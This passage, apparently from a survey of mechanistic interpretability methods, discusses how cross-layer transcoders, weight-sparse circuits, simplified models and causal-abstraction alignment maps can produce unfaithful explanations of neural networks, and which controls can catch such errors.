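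*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network with known weights. The network has two feed-forward layers and four inputs, a to d, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer combines the results and is active only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so the graph showed only one of the network's two steps. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

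The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating four vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 2, so one feature that writes to four layers incurs about half the penalty of four separate features.

The researchers found signs of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B, which had memorised the text of a software licence. The separate transcoders revealed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing these features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". With the cross-layer transcoder, the model appeared to rely only on memorisation.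 The researchers say they can't be certain which account is right, because nobody knows the true circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that merging layers could hide real steps, and they rely on interventions in the original model to catch this. One proposal for preventing it is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Olah suggests Jacobian matching as a possible remedy, in which the transcoder is also trained to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This would penalise some replacements that give the right output through the wrong computation.

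### Models trained with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train new transformers on Python code instead of translating an existing model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many of them.

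To find the circuit for a task, the researchers fix as many nodes as possible at their average activation while keeping the error on the task low. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

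One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feed-forward layer computes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value as its key and copies the second, so the last position attends to the opening mark and retrieves its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, needs no error terms, and applies to every prompt in the task.

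The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. This circuit judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The RASP program for brackets described earlier could turn such averages back into counts, but this circuit doesn't, so a long list should weaken the signal. The researchers confirmed that the model closes long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

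*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues say a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, so they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

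A separately trained sparse model doesn't explain an existing one, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models that were coupled to an ordinary, dense model. A bridge before each attention and feed-forward block converts activations in both directions. Besides predicting text, the sparse model and its bridges have two training goals:

- **Matching activations.** Each bridge learns to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the reverse.
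- **Mixed runs.** A computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other. The sparse model learns to keep the result close to the dense model's own prediction, as measured by KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues tested the coupling on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the value for quotation mark type from double to single and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", which needs a colon after it. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. They call these results preliminary. The two hand-picked examples show that a bridge can carry a meaningful change between the models, but they don't show that both models compute the answer in the same way.

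In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questions whether the small circuits describe even the sparse models, a problem that comes before the bridges. He mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But he also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which a sentence with a man's name had to continue with "is" and one with a woman's name with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right, although the full model had no reason to learn this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

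In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

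Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with averages. Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits, though he notes that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also found that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms performance on the task. But nodes that matter to the full model can still play a different role there than in the circuit, as Drori found for several nodes. He blames this mismatch on the pruning method, not on sparse training. One reader suggested removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of removals. Nobody has shown whether sparse models would keep their 16-fold advantage under such a test.

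## When a translation passes its test and is still wrong

Many of the circuits that Drori pruned from sparse models did well on prompts like those he used for pruning but almost always failed on others. Any translation tested only on familiar inputs can fail like this. Tests that change a network's internal values are stricter, but a translation can pass those too and still misdescribe the network.

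### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. They were always right on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, almost always right on strings with new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

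The second attention layer finds the bracket to close by comparing nesting depths. The researchers simplified this layer in three ways and ran each version inside the model:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They collected the layer's query and key vectors on 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which these vary most, and discarded the rest.
- **Clusters.** They sorted the same vectors into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
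- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. This version needs no sample of data.

A version with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Clustering produced a similar gap. One-hot attention matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it got slightly more brackets right. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either worse or better than it is.

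A simplified version with eight dimensions shows how this could mislead an analyst. At shallower depths, it made the same kind of mistake as the original, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, the original often succeeded but the simplified version did poorly. Someone who studied only the simplified version would explain the shallow errors correctly, but would predict failures at depths 11 and 12 that the original often avoids.

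The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but nesting the Java code more deeply made no visible difference. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. When the researchers reduced one head, apparently an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of such words in Java, but as few as 61% in one of the other languages.

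One likely reason is that the directions with the most variation in training aren't always the ones that matter on unfamiliar inputs. Including unfamiliar inputs in the sample might help, but one-hot attention used no sample and still diverged on deep nesting. The researchers used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps. Passing a 90% match threshold shows only that a program matches the model that often on the test's mixture of inputs.

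### Swapping internal values

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than matching outputs, because it also compares intermediate steps. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change inside the network.

Suppose the task is to read four letters, compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and answer "yes" if both comparisons give the same result. A candidate algorithm sets L to 1 if the first two letters match and −1 if they don't, sets R the same way for the last two, and answers "yes" if L = R.

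An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. It runs the algorithm on the base but replaces one variable with its value from the source. The answer is "yes" for both the base AABB and the source ABCD. Replacing the base's L with the source's gives L = −1 and R = 1, so the answer should change to "no".

To do the same in a network, the analyst needs to know where it stores L. Suppose its hidden vector is h = (L + R, L − R), and it answers "yes" if the first number is larger in size than the second. Neither number is L, but an alignment map recovers both variables:

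φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (L, R)

The analyst applies φ to the base and source vectors, replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, and applies the inverse of φ to return to the network's own coordinates.

| | Base AABB | Source ABCD | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Hidden vector | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Network's answer | yes | yes | no |

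The network passes the test for this pair. Without the map, swapping the first number of the raw vector would have given (−2, 0) and the wrong answer, "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the same swap.

In a real network, nobody knows φ in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it. Researchers freeze the network, decide how many coordinates of φ(h) should represent each variable, and train φ until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's. The training pushes φ towards the answers the researchers hope for, so the test is meaningful only if φ can't produce those answers by itself.

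### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different vectors at every layer. The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, if rounding is ignored.
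3. At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that makes the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem considers only swaps with values that come from real inputs. The proof builds φ one layer at a time:

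1. By the second assumption, the vector at a layer identifies the input. In principle, it therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. The network produces only countably many vectors, but there are uncountably many real numbers. φ can therefore assign each vector a different number in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input, like a serial number.
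3. A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. If the two inputs differ, this combination never occurs on an ordinary run, and it identifies both inputs.
4. The two inputs determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse of φ can send the combination to any unused vector that makes the network give this answer. By the third assumption such vectors exist, and the proof shows that they can't run out.

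In the example, suppose φ maps AABB to (17, 17) and ABCD to (42, 42). Replacing AABB's first coordinate with ABCD's gives (42, 17). No ordinary input maps to (42, 17), so the inverse of φ can send it to any vector that makes the network output "no". In an unaltered run on AABB, the inverse still maps (17, 17) back to the original vector, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't change.

The map is in effect a lookup table of correct answers. The network only has to turn the vector it receives into the answer, which it can do even if it never computed L.

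### Perfect scores on untrained models

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with linear maps. In one experiment, they knew which algorithm each network being studied used because they had trained it to store that algorithm's variables. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each of p, q and r is true if two given vectors are equal. The formula "q and (p or r)" gives the same answers through different intermediate steps.

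| Algorithm trained into the network | Type of map | Score for that algorithm | Score for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Non-linear | about 100% | nearly as high |
| q and (p or r) | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| q and (p or r) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the non-linear map could barely tell them apart.

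The researchers then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named.

Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet with a non-linear map, networks of every size scored 100% on interchange interventions before training, with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The result is also more worrying than the theorem, because the map must have supplied an ability that the network lacked. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

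Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and their experiments show limits to learned maps. The test sentences for the Pythia models were new, but they contained names from the training sentences. When the two sets shared no names, the researchers found no alignment for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map scored fairly high. On another task, a non-linear map passed 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but didn't exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million. A perfect map may exist in theory even if a network of practical size can't learn it.

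### The case for linear maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. Distributed alignment search originally used orthogonal maps, which only rotate or reflect the space. Restricting the maps this way fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations.

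The experiments partly support this choice. In the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

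A search restricted to linear maps could miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, and the researchers cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences this way. But a more flexible search might find variables that the network doesn't use. The researchers call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, analysts have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

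This problem is older than causal abstraction. Researchers had long trained classifiers called probes to read variables from activations, and a complex enough probe can learn to compute a variable instead of reading it. They proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity but never agreed on one.

### A gender direction that controls verbs

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can fail too. They begin with a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They then imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't change the model's behavior.

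For the absurd algorithm "if the subject is masculine, output 'is'; if feminine, output 'are'", an alignment map can read a direction halfway between the idle gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb. In the made-up numbers below, the model outputs "are" when the value along the verb direction is positive.

| Prompt | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −0.5 | is |
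| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the value from "woman" | 0 | 0.5 | are |
| Woman, with the value from "man" | 0 | −1.5 | is |

The two prompts differ by 2 in the gender neuron and not at all in the verb direction. Swapping the value along the diagonal spreads this difference over the neuron and the verb direction, so each changes by 1, which is enough to change "is" to "are". The algorithm predicts both swaps correctly, although gender has no influence on the verb in the model.

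The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Real models have no artificial idle neurons, but they encode many properties that a particular task doesn't need.

A general linear map makes this easier than a rotation does. If it represents the variable with one coordinate, the swap has the form

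h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where r is the direction from which the map reads and w the direction in which it writes. A rotation must use the same direction for both. A general linear map can use different ones, as long as r · w = 1. It can read gender alone and write a large change to the verb direction.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create a parasite feature when three conditions hold. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must steer the output, and the groups must be compact enough that amplifying the difference between them doesn't cause swaps within a group to change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

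For perfect accuracy, the model must also give the algorithm's answers before any swap, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The theorem doesn't list this condition, and the gender example doesn't meet it. After a swap between two feminine prompts, the model still answers "is", although the absurd algorithm outputs "are". The example therefore reproduces the effect of changing gender, but not the whole algorithm.

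The researchers looked for this feature in Pythia-1B and measured how much a swap raised the odds of the verb form that the absurd rule predicts. Plain rotations had some effect. A slightly more flexible map, which rotates the space and then applies a general linear map to two coordinates, had a strong effect across layers. In a similar test on Llama-3.1 8B, they made the topic control the sentiment in sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Changing the subject from food to entertainment, or the reverse, raised the odds of the sentiment assigned to the new topic, relative to the other sentiment, by a factor of 37 on average. The nouns and adjectives in this test were not in the training examples, so the map had not simply memorised words.

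### Carrying in two-digit addition

Addition is a more realistic example than gender controlling verb number, which nobody would seriously propose. One would expect a model to compute a carry when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but earlier researchers could not use rotations to align a carry variable with the model's activations.

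In the swap test, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Swapping in the source's carry value should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the more flexible map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found an alignment in layer 20 that produced such changes with high accuracy, which by the usual standard counts as finding the carry variable.

They then trained maps that used the same distinction to change the answer by other amounts. If the presence or absence of a carry shifted the answer by 3, for example, the swap would have to turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition works this way, but the search found maps with at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount from 1 to 9. A high score for a change of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

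Two further checks suggest that the carry feature is parasitic. The researchers moved prompts around the two-dimensional space identified by the map and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. By contrast, the model does use the subject's number, singular or plural, to choose a verb. For that feature, the two directions could be aligned, and each prompt already lay in the region that produced its correct verb.

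The researchers also deleted the two dimensions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but far too small for a variable that addition depends on. This isn't conclusive because, as the researchers point out, models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The model may also store a real carry variable in a non-linear form that the linear search can't find.

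### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues raised a related objection in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, using Makelov and colleagues' own example of a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The first and third units equal x, and the second is always 0. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output.

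An analyst could instead swap values along the diagonal between the first two units. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the first unit rises from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the analyst had found where the network stores x. But the network ignores the first unit, and the second is never active on a real input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

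Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions splits the swapped direction into a part that has no effect on the next layer and a part that does. If swapping only the second part has a much smaller effect, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues find that this test also rejects the correct explanation. When they apply it to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

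This result depends on a technical choice. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales each part to a length of 1, which they say would make the third unit look even more illusory. In this example, it has the opposite effect:

| Output after the swap (base 1, source 5) | Third unit | Disputed diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| Only the part that the next layer reads | 1.8 | 2.6 |
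| The same part, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

The test makes the genuine unit look worse than the disputed direction without rescaling, and both pass with it. Either way, the test fails to distinguish them in this network. This supports the reply's conclusion that the test is unreliable, but not its claim about rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs naturally cause activations to vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good representation will usually lie partly in those directions. They consider this a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion.

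Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. When Makelov and colleagues looked for a variable recording the order of names in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, interchange intervention accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model completes the test sentences correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the intervention changed the gap between the two names' scores, which can shift considerably without changing the prediction.

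The reply is convincing about ignored directions, but it doesn't remove the problem that *Parasite Features* describes. In that problem, the separating direction may carry information that the model uses for other tasks, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The combination is misleading because the model doesn't connect the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case, but they have no general definition of when two directions are unconnected. Gender and verb number are obviously unconnected, but an analyst would have to investigate less familiar pairs case by case.

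### Several interpretations of one network

A translation can also mislead because it is only one of several that fit. A program that computes x − x + x returns its input, and one could say that either the first x or the last supplies the result. Wu and colleagues see the three-unit network as a similar case. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed more generally that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that this problem affects both analysts who start with an algorithm and look for it in a network and those who first find a circuit and then interpret it.

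More than one interpretation can pass the same test, so one good fit isn't evidence against alternatives that nobody has tried. The interpretations aren't all equally good, though, since further tests can rule some out.

Sun and Toneva address the narrower question of whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to state what it is. Their method creates variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the variants should work the same way as the original. It then measures how similar two models are by how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into the other's.

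If two models work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If they work differently, it should nearly always be closer to its own variant. Each round makes one comparison for each model. With s as the number of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant and n as the number of rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Over ten rounds, 11 such results out of 20 give a congruity of 0.9, while 20 out of 20 give 0.

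To calibrate the score, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

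They then compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models complete sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, so an analyst might study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger. But some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

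The method relies on knowing which components are irrelevant, so a wrong circuit could produce variants that don't work like the original. It also measures similarity with linear maps, which may miss differences in how models use information. Even a correct result shows only that two models work alike. If an analyst has misinterpreted one of them, transferring the interpretation to the other repeats the mistake.

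### Controls that would catch these errors

The simplest control is to repeat the search for a map on an untrained network with the same architecture. If a map also scores highly there, the score doesn't show that the trained network uses the algorithm. A map can pass this control and still be wrong, because a parasite feature can join two directions that exist only in a trained model.

The test data should also include new kinds of input, such as names, bracket patterns or programming languages absent from training. The perfect scores of the untrained Pythia models show that new examples of a familiar kind are not enough. A parasite feature can work even on unfamiliar words, as it did in the sentiment experiment.

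Training the map towards a nonsensical effect, as the addition experiment did, is a better check for parasite features. Deleting the supposed variable also helps, for the same reason that deleting an attention head is a useful comparison for replacing it with code.

Analysts should also report how flexible the map was. They can begin with individual neurons, then try rotations, general linear maps and small non-linear networks, and give the score for each. If only the most flexible map succeeds, the result needs more support from the other controls. No agreed threshold separates a map that finds a variable from one that creates it.

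When a task has few possible inputs, researchers can check them all or use a formal verifier. This would have caught the histogram program that passed its sampled test but failed on seven identical values. Testing the intermediate steps as thoroughly would require trying every pair of base and source inputs. The histogram task has 335,922 inputs, so this means about 113 billion swaps per variable. Even then, an unrestricted map could score 100% for the wrong algorithm, so the map must still be restricted.
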